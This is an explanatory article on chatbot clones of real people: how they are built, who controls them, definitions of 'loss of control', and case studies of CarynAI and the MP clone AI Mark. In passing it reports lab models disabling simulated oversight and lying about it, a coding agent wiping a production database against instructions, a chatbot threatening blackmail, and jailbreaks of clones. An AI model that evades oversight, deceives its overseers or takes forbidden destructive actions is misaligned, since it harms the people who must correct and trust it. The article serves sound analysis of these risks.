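# Could a chatbot that speaks for a person go rogue? Loss of control in deployed conversational systems

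## What losing control of a chatbot that speaks for a person would mean

An AI clone is a chatbot that imitates a specific real person in words, and often in voice or image too. That person is the represented person, whether or not they agreed to it. Clones have talked to fans, voters and customers since at least 2023, and some have embarrassed the people they spoke for. CarynAI, an influencer's paid clone, for example, turned sexual in its conversations with customers. In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that Meta was building an animated clone of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to talk with employees in his place (also published in The Irish Times as *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff*, 2026). People familiar with the project said that Meta was training the clone on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy, and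 that influencers might one day get the same tool.

People commonly fear that a clone will "go rogue" or that somebody will "lose control" of it, but both phrases are imprecise. Two American senators have proposed a definition of loss of control that covers any AI system that departs from its operator's rules, while many researchers reserve the term for systems that nobody can bring back under control without unacceptable sacrifices. A clone that breaks its operator's rules for an afternoon would meet the senators' definition but not the narrower one. Applying either definition requires knowing roughly how a clone works and who can alter it.

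### How a clone is built

Suppose a city councillor wants voters to get answers at any hour, so she hires a small software company to put a chatbot clone of her on her website. The company is the operator, the party that configures the chatbot and offers it to the public. Training a language model from scratch would cost far too much, so the company will almost certainly rent one from a model developer and build the chatbot around it.

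The rented model only computes, for a given stretch of text, the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To make it answer as the councillor, the company writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. The prompt might contain her biography, an order to answer in the first person, a list of subjects to refuse and a few lines on tone.

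Next, the company can use her own texts in two ways. With retrieval, a search program looks through her speeches, newsletters and voting record for passages close to the voter's question and pastes them into the model's input. With fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on her texts, which changes its internal numbers to make her turns of phrase more probable. If a retrieved newsletter causes trouble, somebody can delete it in a minute, but a habit learned through fine-tuning stays until the company retrains the model or goes back to an older copy.

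A separate speech model, trained on recordings of her voice, reads aloud any text that reaches it. One filter therefore checks what the voter types, and another checks the reply before the voter sees or hears it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. The computing demand is a bigger problem for a clone that talks than for one that types, because every added check lengthens the pause before it speaks. According to The Irish Times, Meta has had trouble scaling its lifelike characters because realism without lag takes so much computing.

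None of these parts holds a stock of approved sentences. The model draws one token from its probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

P(reply) = P(token 1 | everything before it) × P(token 2 | everything before it) × …

The model generates each token from all the text before it, including the system prompt, the retrieved passages and everything the voter has typed. The system prompt makes rude replies less probable, often much less, but rarely makes them impossible. The same is true of fine-tuning. An operator can remove the randomness by always using the most probable token, but nobody will have foreseen the question or read the reply in advance. Only the output filter can stop a finished reply, and it must first detect that the reply is bad.

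The company may not find out in time, because testing covers far fewer replies than real use. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one reply in 10,000 would make the councillor wince. A tester who tries 500 conversations of one reply each has about a 5% chance of seeing such a reply. After 20,000 replies to voters, the chance that at least one voter has received one is about 86%.

Real failures are also less evenly spread than that sum assumes, because a model can learn the wrong lesson from training. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this goal misgeneralisation and give the example of an AI agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues add that developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours a model will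 show. The councillor's archive could lead to a similar mistake. If most of her recorded answers to criticism come from the council chamber, where she is sharp with rivals, a model that learns from them may be just as sharp with a critical voter.

### Who can change it, and who can switch it off

At least five parties have some control over a clone, and their powers differ considerably. The arrangement below is typical, though contracts vary.

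| Party | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Represented person (the councillor) | The texts and recordings she supplies; her orders to the operator | Often nothing directly; she can withdraw consent and ask |
| Operator (the software company) | System prompt, retrieved texts, fine-tuning, filters, choice of model | The whole clone, or one feature such as the voice |
| Model developer | The model itself, its trained refusals, which versions remain on offer | The operator's access to the model |
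| Hosting platform (the site or app where users find the clone) | Age limits, rules for clones, how easily users find them | The clone's page or account |
| User (the voter) | The conversation, through his own messages | His own session |

The councillor's name is on every reply, but she has less technical control over the clone than anyone except the voter. If she reads a reply she dislikes at midnight, she has to reach someone at the company to get the clone changed. The model developer can alter the clone without having heard of her, because a new version of the model changes the probabilities of different replies even when the system prompt stays the same.

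One company may fill several of these roles. Meta develops models, operates its own chatbots and runs the apps where people use them. Its AI Studio service lets creators build AI versions of themselves to chat with fans. According to The Irish Times, Meta has restricted teenagers' access to its AI characters since January 2026, after reports of users generating overtly sexual ones. A platform can make that kind of decision without consulting the people whose clones it hosts. In Zuckerberg's case, the person represented also runs the operator, the model developer and the platform, which will not be true of anyone else's clone.

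The user's row needs a qualification because his messages are part of the text from which the model computes its next token, so he too shifts the probabilities. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, but this is a learned tendency that a determined user can sometimes overcome. A message designed to make the chatbot break its operator's rules is called a jailbreak.

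### One insult, several definitions

Suppose a voter complains to the councillor's clone one evening about a closed library, and the clone calls him a sponger who should find a job. He posts a screenshot. Forty minutes later, one of the councillor's staff sees it and rings the company, which switches the clone off an hour after the insult. The shutdown works on the first attempt, and no other copy is running.

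By the strictest definitions in use, nobody has lost control. Bengio and colleagues, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), define loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The company regained control with one command. The 2025 edition of the same report said "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a case would count if recovery was costly but possible. The new wording includes such cases, but this makes no difference to the councillor, who needed only a phone call. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses the definition to limit emergency planning to catastrophic cases.

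*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control in much the same way, as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path back. Under this definition, control can be lost because AI systems actively undermine it, as in films, or because people passively give it up. The second route fits clones better. A councillor's staff could stop reading the transcripts, let the clone answer everyone, and discover after a year that voters hold her to promises she never made. That would be a real loss to her, but the off switch would still work, so it would not count as loss of control under this definition either.

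The European Union's wording is harder to apply. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The company could modify the clone and shut it down. But it had told the model to be polite and the model produced an insult, so on a literal reading the company could not reliably direct it, and the insult counts as a loss of control.

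Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, consider this literal reading and reject it. They point out that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One voter's bad experience with a chatbot meets neither condition. Their argument looks sound if the fault is in one company's system prompt, but weaker if it is in the rented model, because thousands of other operators may be renting the same one.

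Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went much further in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. They list seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which makes a loss-of-control scenario. Some are grave, such as subverting shutdown mechanisms. Others are mild, such as behaving contrary to instructions, deviating from rules set by designers or operators, or operating beyond the scope they intended. The insult meets at least one of these milder criteria, even if the company had switched the clone off within a second, because those clauses set no minimum for how long the behaviour lasts or how much harm it does.

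The duties in the Senate bill are narrower than the definition. They apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant for the largest models. Someone who "substantially modifies" such a system also counts as a developer. The bill might therefore cover a company that fine-tunes a very large model on a councillor's speeches, but it probably would not cover one that only writes a system prompt.

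Engineers offer some support for the broad usage. Barrett and colleagues start from a method for analysing accidents in safety-critical industries, in which control is lost when a system violates its safety constraints. If the company had made "no abuse of voters" a constraint, then control was briefly lost at the moment of the reply. Stix and colleagues found similar usage in other industries. In the car industry, the term can refer to a yaw motion that takes a vehicle off the driver's intended path, so a skid counts even if the driver straightens out two seconds later. In aviation, it can refer to a departure from the intended flight path.

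*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, under which control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. After the insult, the developer could still steer the chatbot. Developers have never been able to reliably predict single replies, so if "predict" meant that, every language model would have been out of control from the start. The definition only makes sense for behaviour in general, and one reply is little evidence of that. For its own study, the paper narrows the definition further, to systems that seek power and resist correction.

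Stix and colleagues classify such events by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction. They do not count deviation as loss of control. Their examples of deviation include a coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions, and the insult belongs in the same category.

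They based their boundary on 40 scenarios of loss of control found in 130 works. Twelve were concrete enough to estimate a cost, and all 12 were above about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a United States government assessment of national-level risks. They convert dollars to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log(cost) / log(550 trillion), which puts the threshold at 62. If the insult costs $50,000 in staff time, apologies and repairs, it scores 32. Because the scale is logarithmic, that score is about half the threshold's, even though $50,000 is only 1/28,000 of $1.4 billion.

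Money is a poor measure of what a clone can do to the person it imitates, and Stix and colleagues concede that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy. A more important weakness here is that, for want of better data, they used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so an event cannot be rated both minor and unstoppable, as a clone can be. Suppose the company had built the councillor's clone on a freely downloadable model, and somebody copied the clone and shared it. Each copy would do modest harm, but nobody could recall them all. As Uuk and colleagues summarise the three degrees of loss of control, deviation is low on both axes, bounded loss is high on severity alone and strict loss is high on both. None of the three covers low severity with high persistence. The leaked clone would not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition either, because whoever runs a copy controls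 it, even though the councillor has lost control for good.

### Whose control, and over what

The leaked copy suggests that these definitions leave something out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the missing piece is control itself, because writers on the subject discuss at length how it might be lost but seldom say what it is. The paper's own definition starts with the person, who is in control if she can choose goals and then reliably reach them. A goal must be "plausibly attainable" and must not be something that would happen anyway. Whoever sets the goal is the "entity", which may be one person or a whole company, and whatever the entity uses to reach it is the "system". For the councillor, a suitable goal would be that every voter who writes gets a civil and accurate account of her views. Her system is the clone, the company, the filters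 and her own staff taken together.

Chin and colleagues set out four requirements, including that the entity can set goals and reset them when they fail. The councillor can do this if her contract lets her say "no more answers about the library" and the company acts on it.

Control also requires a working loop: the system senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again. In the councillor's case, the sensing step barely worked. Nobody at the company was watching the replies, so detection depended on the insulted voter and his screenshot. Deciding and intervening then took twenty minutes. An operator that wanted to shorten the hour would gain much more from reading its own logs than from a faster off switch.

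Requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, means that a system needs a range of responses at least as wide as the range of disturbances it will meet. A filter that holds a list of swear words has too little variety, because "sponger" is not a swear word and there are countless ways to insult someone politely. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it actually does when running. A company may have a filter that catches contempt but leave it off because it delays the voice by a second, so the capacity exists but does not help the voter.

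Finally, the goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goal of the whole. The company may want long conversations because it charges by the minute, while the councillor wants short, correct ones. Chin and colleagues classify Air Canada's chatbot, which issued discounts against company policy, as a failure of this sort. They also say that rules that force alignment usually reduce variety, a trade-off that anyone who configures a clone will face. For example, a clone that may only recite press releases won't insult anyone, but it can't answer most questions.

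On this account, control always belongs to somebody and exists at some level. It is a function that takes a goal and a system and returns yes or no, so one person can be in control of one goal and not of another. That evening, the councillor was in control throughout for the goal "we can stop the clone within a day", but not for "no voter gets an insult from me". The company was in control of its servers, but for forty minutes it controlled nothing that happened in its product's conversations. If the voter had been a prankster who wanted a scandalous screenshot, he would have been the only person fully in control that evening, because he got what he wanted.

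The definition's drawback is its breadth. Chin and colleagues leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, so whether one insult in 10,000 replies counts as losing control depends on what the councillor set out to achieve. If she wanted perfection, she lost control, or perhaps never had it, since perfection was not plausibly attainable. If she wanted the chatbot to do better than an overworked assistant, she may have kept control. They also observe that people have been losing control in this sense for as long as they have had plans, and that a human can lose control without any AI gaining it. This makes losing control sound less dramatic, which is probably right for a chatbot on a councillor's website.

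### Four things people call "going rogue"

The sentence on the voter's screen could have come about in at least four ways, but newspapers will describe any of them as the councillor's clone going rogue.

The clone may have followed bad instructions. Someone on the councillor's team may have wanted a sharper tone and written a system prompt telling the model to be blunt and never back down. In that case the model did roughly what it was told, and the fault can be found and fixed in the prompt.

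The clone may have yielded to a user. In this case, the voter spent half an hour coaxing it to speak "off the record" and left the coaxing out of his screenshot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The full transcript would show whether this happened. If it did, the company needs better filters or a model that resists pressure better. Even without deliberate coaxing, a model can gradually move away from its assigned character over a long conversation, which researchers call persona drift.

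The chatbot may also have malfunctioned after a change, even though the original prompt was fine and the voter was polite. The model developer may have released a new version, or the company may have added a line to the prompt that had an unexpected effect. Investigators can check for this by comparing the date of the change with the date of the malfunction and running the old and new versions side by side. The operator or developer usually fixes the problem with a rollback, which restores the earlier version.

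The last possibility, and the one the word "rogue" suggests, is that the system was pursuing a goal against its operator. A single insult cannot show this. Behaviour that returned after the company had corrected the prompt, for instance, or that stopped whenever staff were watching and resumed when they left, would suggest it more strongly. Researchers have produced similar behaviour in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, when told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 such studies and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", by which they mean that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws, not that the risk is small. None of the studies gave them much confidence that its results would carry over to systems in ordinary use. The systems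 studied date from mid-2025 or earlier and were already a generation old when the assessment came out. A clone that can only talk would have few ways to act on such a goal, while one that can send messages or publish posts has more, depending on its permissions, meaning what it is authorised to do with the tools it can reach.

Threatening words are weak evidence that a chatbot has a harmful goal. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe a user who received a message from an early version of a leading chatbot that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you" and continued with similar threats. They call the chatbot misaligned only in the sense that no one intended this output. A model trained on a lot of fiction can produce such a message without any plan behind it, so a reader cannot tell from the words alone which of the four explanations is correct.

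There are good reasons not to use one word for all of this. It leads people to the wrong fix, since a rollback does nothing for a system prompt that was bad from the start, and a better prompt does little against a faulty new model. It is also convenient for whoever made the mistake, because "the clone went rogue" leaves out the employee who typed "never back down". Stix and colleagues add a policy concern. If people raise the alarm over events that fall short of loss of control, the public may come to see the whole subject as remote and speculative, and miss the early signs of something worse.

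The reply is that small failures reveal weak control. Stix and colleagues themselves partly agree, allowing that some contained deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for graver events. Barrett and colleagues hold that a control system can degrade gradually until control is lost. Bengio and colleagues are less sure, and say it is unclear whether cases like the threatening chatbot foreshadow more harmful behaviour.

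The strength of the reply depends on whether the question is about the company or the model. The councillor's evening is strong evidence about the company, because nobody at the company was watching, and nobody would have been watching if the clone had given voters the wrong date for an election, whatever the cause. It is much weaker evidence about the model, because the clone switched off at the first attempt, and a system that does not resist being switched off is almost no evidence about one that would. It therefore makes sense to name the cause of each failure separately, and to ask in every case who noticed it, how long that took and who could switch the system off.

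## CarynAI, an influencer's paid clone that turned sexual

In May 2023, Caryn Marjorie, a 23-year-old influencer with about 1.8 million Snapchat followers, began selling access to an AI clone of herself. CarynAI talked with fans in an imitation of her voice for one dollar a minute. Within days it was having sexually explicit conversations, and Marjorie told the press that it seemed to have gone rogue. She later moved to another operator and ended that version in early 2024, but the company that built the original kept a copy running without her.

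### From launch to shutdown

Lorenz (2023), in *An influencer's AI clone will be your girlfriend for $1 a minute*, reports that Marjorie spent about five hours a day in a group on the messaging app Telegram that her keenest fans paid to join, and still could not answer everyone. She chose Forever Voices, a company of about ten people, to run her clone. Its founder and chief executive, John Meyer, first built a chatbot that spoke in his late father's voice. He then made talking versions of Steve Jobs, Donald Trump and Taylor Swift, mostly to promote the company.

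Forever Voices rented GPT-4 from OpenAI, which made OpenAI the model developer. According to Sternlicht (2023), in *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI’s technology to create an A.I. version*, CarynAI's developers analysed 2,000 hours of Marjorie's YouTube videos to imitate her speech and personality. CarynAI's website instead described the 2,000 hours as time spent designing and coding the bot, according to Newshub's *Caryn Marjorie says her 'AI girlfriend' digital twin has gone rogue* (2023). Neither description shows whether the videos were used for fine-tuning, for retrieval or only to copy her voice, so it is unclear how much of Marjorie's speech and personality the text model had learned.

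Before the public launch, the company ran a beta test on Telegram for about a week, with some 1,000 users who paid for their time. An income statement that Marjorie's business manager showed to Sternlicht put the week's revenue at $71,610. At a dollar a minute, that is nearly 1,200 hours of conversation, or about 72 minutes per user. (Marjorie gave Lorenz a higher figure for the first week, more than $100,000.)

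So much conversation should have shown that the bot would talk about sex. Marjorie nevertheless told Sternlicht that it did not engage with sexual advances. Sternlicht tried it, and within ten minutes it was talking about undressing her. She reported that the bot did not initiate sexual encounters, but it followed readily and in detail once she raised the subject. Her article appeared on 9 May, the day CarynAI opened to the public. A reporter for Vice found that the bot talked about little besides sex.

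By 12 May, Marjorie had told the news site Insider that CarynAI "was not programmed to do this and has seemed to go rogue". She said she had meant it to be "flirty and fun" and that her team was working around the clock to fix it. Meanwhile, demand had grown quickly. In *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users* (2023), Sternlicht reported the manager's claim that 8,000 people had paid for ten minutes or more in two days. Marjorie was also getting death threats from people who objected to the idea of an AI girlfriend. CarynAI stopped taking new customers, then began admitting 500 a day.

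The fix seems to have been incomplete. On 25 May, The Vibes (2023) reported that the creators said the bot could not hold sexually explicit conversations, but some customers said it could if they prompted it well.

On 23 October 2023, CarynAI stopped responding. 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* links the outage to Meyer's arrest for allegedly trying to set his own apartment on fire. Marjorie said that she had ended her relationship with Forever Voices and would continue CarynAI. She sold the rights to use her digital version to BanterAI, a start-up that marketed "AI phone calls" with influencers. *An influencer's AI clone started offering fans 'mind-blowing sexual experiences'* (Henrickson and Carlon, 2024) reports that the new version was meant to be friendly rather than romantic, but users became sexually aggressive with it too. Marjorie said that CarynAI's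 answers disturbed her more than the users' messages. She ended this version in early 2024, feeling that she no longer controlled her own persona.

Henrickson and Carlon, two researchers at Australian universities, are the main source for those later months. Henrickson was in professional contact with Marjorie, whose team answered questions and approved the researchers' article for publication. The article is therefore well informed but not independent.

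### Whether it went rogue

Marjorie's claim that nobody programmed CarynAI for sex may well be true, but it explains little, because nobody programs a language model's replies one by one. The claim could be true whether the system prompt forbade explicit talk, never mentioned it, or invited it in milder terms.

The OECD's *Influencer’s AI Clone Goes Rogue Offering Sexual Chats* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has since presented the claim as fact. Its machine-written summary describes the bot as returning users' advances "contrary to its programming". Marjorie gave a different explanation in May 2023. According to Newshub, she called CarynAI "adaptive" and said that one of the first things her fans did was push it past its limits. By her account, users had jailbroken the bot.

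A simpler possibility is that the bot's instructions cast it as a girlfriend. Marjorie called CarynAI a "virtual girlfriend", and Meyer hoped to sell similar companions based on other influencers and on adult film stars. A prompt that assigns this role makes sexual replies more likely even if it never mentions sex, because lovers in a model's training text often talk about it. Sternlicht doubted that the team could have been surprised, since sex was an obvious attraction for many users.

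A small detail in her test supports this explanation. When she asked about CarynAI's family and birthday, it answered that it was a "digital girlfriend" without a factual biography. GPT-4 might have produced that wording by itself, but it reads like something from the bot's instructions. If so, Forever Voices had told the bot to avoid Marjorie's private life, and in this conversation the bot followed that restriction but not the supposed one on sex.

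Henrickson and Carlon's chats support the same conclusion. CarynAI started the sexual talk, describing itself as an eager and explicit girlfriend and asking whether they were ready. If the bot turned sexual only because users pushed it past its limits, it should not have started such talk itself. Sternlicht had seen no such behavior in early May. Forever Voices may have changed the prompt between the two tests, or the difference may be chance, since each tester saw only a small sample. Henrickson and Carlon also don't give the date of their chats or the messages that came before the sexual talk.

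Still, users contributed a good deal to the sexual talk, whether they pushed the bot on purpose or it drifted over a long conversation. The best evidence is the BanterAI version, which had a new operator, a less romantic persona and presumably new instructions. But Marjorie found that it went along with "a really dark fantasy" whenever a user wanted one. If the girlfriend role had been the only cause, the sexual talk should have faded. The comparison is imperfect, because BanterAI may have kept parts of the old prompt, and some fans will have arrived expecting the old CarynAI.

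*Everything to everyone, all at once* (2025), an article in New Media & Society, compares CarynAI with Marina Abramović's 1974 performance *Rhythm 0*, in which the artist stood still and let her audience do what they liked to her. The comparison fits in that the bot went along with nearly every user, but Abramović was present and could have left.

Charging by the minute only weakly explains what the model said, though it better explains what the company failed to do. Amy Webb, chief executive of the consulting firm Future Today Institute, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands chatted with this AI ‘virtual girlfriend.’ Then things got even weirder* (2023) that a system that earns more the longer people stay will probably encourage behaviour that nobody would want in real life. But GPT-4 does not receive billing information, so income could shape its replies only through people's decisions,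 such as writing prompts to prolong conversations or training the bot on the longest ones, and nobody has shown that staff did either.

The company set only mild limits on heavy use. Meyer told Sternlicht that at two hours of use a day his team "might" start to slow the bot down in subtle ways. Less than a week later, Lorenz reported that CarynAI wound conversations down after about an hour but had no hard limit. Marjorie told the Los Angeles Times that she had seen fans spend thousands of dollars within days, and $2,000 buys more than 33 hours. She presented the cap of 500 new users a day as the remedy, but that cap did not limit existing users.

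But her business plan did not depend on such customers. She hoped for $5 million a month from 20,000 subscribers, which is $250 each a month, or a little over eight minutes of chat a day. The average beta user already talked for longer than that. The plan needed people to come back, which is a reason to make a bot pleasing but not necessarily explicit.

The most likely explanation is a combination of a romantic role, a model that goes along with its user, and an operator with little financial reason to act quickly. This doesn't require a system with aims of its own, and nobody has reported that CarynAI resisted a correction. We can't tell how much each factor contributed without the system prompt and a record of its changes. If the prompt clearly banned explicit talk, the guardrails failed and Marjorie's statement was roughly fair. If it did not mention the subject, the company was careless.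 If it told the bot to be seductive, the clone did what its operator had asked. An investigator with the prompt and the same version of GPT-4 could also delete the romantic lines and see whether the bot still started sexual conversations.

### What Marjorie could not do

Marjorie spoke in May 2023 of "restructuring what it can and can't do", so she evidently had some say in the design. But any change to the hosted bot had to go through Forever Voices, and owning the persona did not let her inspect the instructions on the company's servers. She also could not easily check what the bot said. She told Lorenz that the service was end-to-end encrypted and that she could see a conversation only if the user shared it. She therefore depended on journalists and volunteers to tell her what the first version was saying in her name.

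She later told Henrickson and Carlon that many of the chat logs she had read were too frightening to talk about. Both statements can be true if users had sent her their chats or if BanterAI gave her access that Forever Voices had not, but the public record does not show whether either happened. Encryption can stop outsiders from reading a message in transit, but a language model needs readable text to compute a reply, so the operator's system had to handle every message in readable form.

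She also could not control when the clone ran. In October 2023 it stopped because of its operator's personal troubles, and fans who had paid for it lost access while she looked for another company. After she left, Forever Voices ran its own version of CarynAI until shortly before Henrickson and Carlon wrote about it in mid-2024. Somebody had presumably restarted the company's bots, since 404 Media had found them not working the previous autumn.

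Whether Marjorie could have forced the company to delete its copy depends on a contract that neither side has published. She did end BanterAI's version, so a cooperative vendor or a better contract can evidently make up for some of the control that the represented person lacks. A clause requiring the operator to delete the voice model, the prompt and the logs when the contract ended would have helped her more than any improvement in the bot's behavior.

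Marjorie had advertised CarynAI as a nonjudgmental listener, and users told it their innermost thoughts, some of them deeply troubling. She believed that some of what they wrote would have been illegal if they had addressed it to a real person. Although the chatbot used her name and voice, the companies ran the systems that stored the chat logs. She could not answer for what happened to those logs, and she might never have known if a fan had described a plan to hurt somebody.

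### What people fear from a clone of themselves

In 2023, Patrick Yung Kang Lee, Ning Ma, Ig-Jae Kim and Dongwook Yoon published an interview study, *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships*. The University of British Columbia (UBC) computer science department announced the study in *AI cloning* (2023), and Yoon explains the method in UBC Magazine's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*. The researchers showed eight speculative scenarios about AI clones to 20 participants of varied ages and backgrounds, who then reflected on how they felt and on what the clones might do to their sense of self and their relationships. The researchers grouped the answers into three fears.

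They call one of them doppelganger-phobia, a fear of the clone itself and of its misuse, in which the copy exploits and displaces the identity of the original. CarynAI bears out the fear of misuse, but the clone did not displace Marjorie, at least commercially. Within weeks of the launch, she was also charging fans at least $5 to message her directly on Fanfix, a platform for paid content, so the clone had become the cheaper alternative.

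Identity fragmentation is the worry that a person who has been copied will lose some of her uniqueness and her coherent view of herself. Marjorie's case offers little evidence either way. At the launch she called CarynAI "an extension of my consciousness", and by the end she felt she had lost control of the persona, but that doesn't necessarily mean her sense of who she was had changed.

The researchers use "living memories" to describe two risks that arise when people talk to a clone of someone they already know, as a widower might talk to a copy of his wife. The clone may misrepresent that person, or the user may become too attached to it. Both happened with Marjorie's clone, though her fans mostly knew her through a screen. The explicit chats misrepresented her, if her account of what she wanted is true, and one fan built a shrine-like wall of her photographs with the bot's encouragement.

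The match supports only limited conclusions. Twenty people imagining a clone can show what there is to worry about, but not how common each worry is or how often it comes true, and the choice of scenarios partly determines what they discuss. Marjorie's is one real case, and an unusual one, because she had asked for the clone and earned money from it. The three fears also leave out her dependence on a vendor, perhaps because people who only imagine a clone have no vendor to depend on. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Yoon and Kim also worked on, studied clones that act for people on social media. It warned of damage to reputation and online relationships, which is closer to what Marjorie complained of.

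Yoon's advice to designers includes moderation and expiry dates for user-generated data. If enforced, an expiry date would have removed the fans' confessions from Forever Voices' systems whether or not Marjorie still had a contract with the company.

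## AI Mark, a British MP's clone and the limits on what it could say

Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley, launched AI Mark on 5 August 2025 as Britain's first virtual MP. He read every conversation that people had with it, whereas Marjorie could read her clone's conversations only if users shared them with her. By the time he shut it down that December, he had tightened its limits so far that it responded only to key phrases. He had feared that it would say something horrific, and by all accounts it never did. Its most serious reported error was a polite answer that misstated how he had voted on benefits.

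### From a voice recording to a shutdown

The idea came from a constituent, Jeremy Smith, whose start-up, Neural Voice, makes talking assistants for phone lines and websites. Smith offered the clone for free. Sewards had received more than 6,000 messages in his first three months as an MP and had told the BBC that no single person could answer them all, according to Miller's *Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself*. Neural Voice had tried politics before, when its chairman, Steve Endacott, stood for Parliament in 2024 as the human stand-in for a chatbot called AI Steve. He came last with 179 votes, according to PC Gamer's *UK politician unveils dead-eyed, Pixar-looking AI doppelganger*.

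Sewards's *What 'AI Mark' taught me about the realities of the new technology* describes a clone built much like the imaginary councillor's. He and Neural Voice started from GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and fed it his stances, speeches and usual answers to casework, meaning constituents' individual problems with things like housing. West Leeds Dispatch's *MP Mark Sewards launches AI version of himself* adds his social media profiles and past correspondence. One component turned the caller's speech into text, and another read the reply aloud in a copy of Sewards's voice, which Smith made from about two hours of recordings. Sewards later thought the copy sounded too posh. Some people also thought it sounded angry when it could not answer a question, a fault that reading the replies would not have revealed.

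Sewards writes that he tested the clone extensively before the launch, but he doesn't say how many conversations he tried or what he asked. He expected journalists to try to break it, so he sent it to them first. This was an inexpensive form of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail so that its makers can fix the faults, but it had the drawback that the journalists published what they found.

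For *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*, a PoliticsHome reporter spent an hour with AI Mark on launch day. Asked what vegetable it would be, it chose a potato. It matched each political party with a biscuit, gave Sewards a drag name, and wrote a haiku about Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, that ended "bold and controversial". It also wrote a Tinder profile for Sewards, who has a wife and children. Sewards promised to "tighten" the clone.

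Other reporters that week complained instead that AI Mark evaded questions. PC Gamer's reviewer could not get its views on education or AI, or an answer to whether a potato would be more helpful. Miller, who tried it for the Washington Post, found no missteps but several evasions. When he asked which issues mattered most to Sewards' constituents, it replied that it did not have that information in its "knowledge base". Sewards may have already restricted what the clone could say by then, but a handful of replies from each group of reporters is too few to tell.

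Most of the traffic came from social media, and some people spent hours trying to make the clone misbehave. One of them, apparently in Ukraine, tried in long conversations to get it to support various repressive regimes, but its replies kept favouring democracy. Sewards credits his guardrails, but GPT-4o mini would probably have given similar answers without them.

Mark Sewards has given two accounts of when he imposed the strictest limits. In his article, he said it was after thousands of conversations. In a parliamentary debate on 10 December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Mark Sewards and Luke Charters* (2025), he said it was before he released AI Mark to the public. The article is more likely to be right, because the public version was still writing dating profiles on launch day. He also said in the debate that he had decided that month to shut the clone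 down, because he was not willing to take his staff away from real casework to refine it. West Leeds Dispatch's *Mark Sewards MP halts AI ‘robo MP’ experiment* reports that he publicly cited limitations in what it could do.

### How an operator restricts a chatbot

Sewards calls all the limits on AI Mark "guardrails", and by "lifting" them he means making them stricter. The word covers several mechanisms that operators usually combine. He does not list the ones AI Mark had, but its replies suggest that it had most of them.

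The easiest limit to add is an instruction in the system prompt. An instruction to respect all parties will prevent most insults, and AI Mark refused to insult other politicians or rank the parties "by vibes". It did, however, compare Reform to a plain digestive biscuit, "straightforward but can be polarizing". An instruction only makes some replies less probable, and whoever writes it has to foresee what people will ask. Neural Voice presumably did not foresee that anyone would bring up Tinder. *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, points out that no engineer can consider every combination of inputs, which makes such rules very hard to test.

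An operator can also restrict which subjects a chatbot discusses. The system prompt, or a small separate model called a classifier, identifies questions on other subjects, and the chatbot declines them. Newsflare's *Labour MP launches UK's 'first virtual MP' with AI chatbot* includes a reply in which AI Mark called Donald Trump "a bit outside what I'm here for". Such limits keep a clone away from areas where it could embarrass somebody, but it is hard to define which questions to permit. Sewards told the debate that AI Mark had given the population of Vietnam and tried to predict the weather there. Yet it told PC Gamer's reviewer nothing about education just after naming school funding as one of Sewards' concerns.

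A chatbot can also give wrong answers on a permitted subject. New York City ran a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. City officials added disclaimers and seem to have narrowed the range of questions it would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

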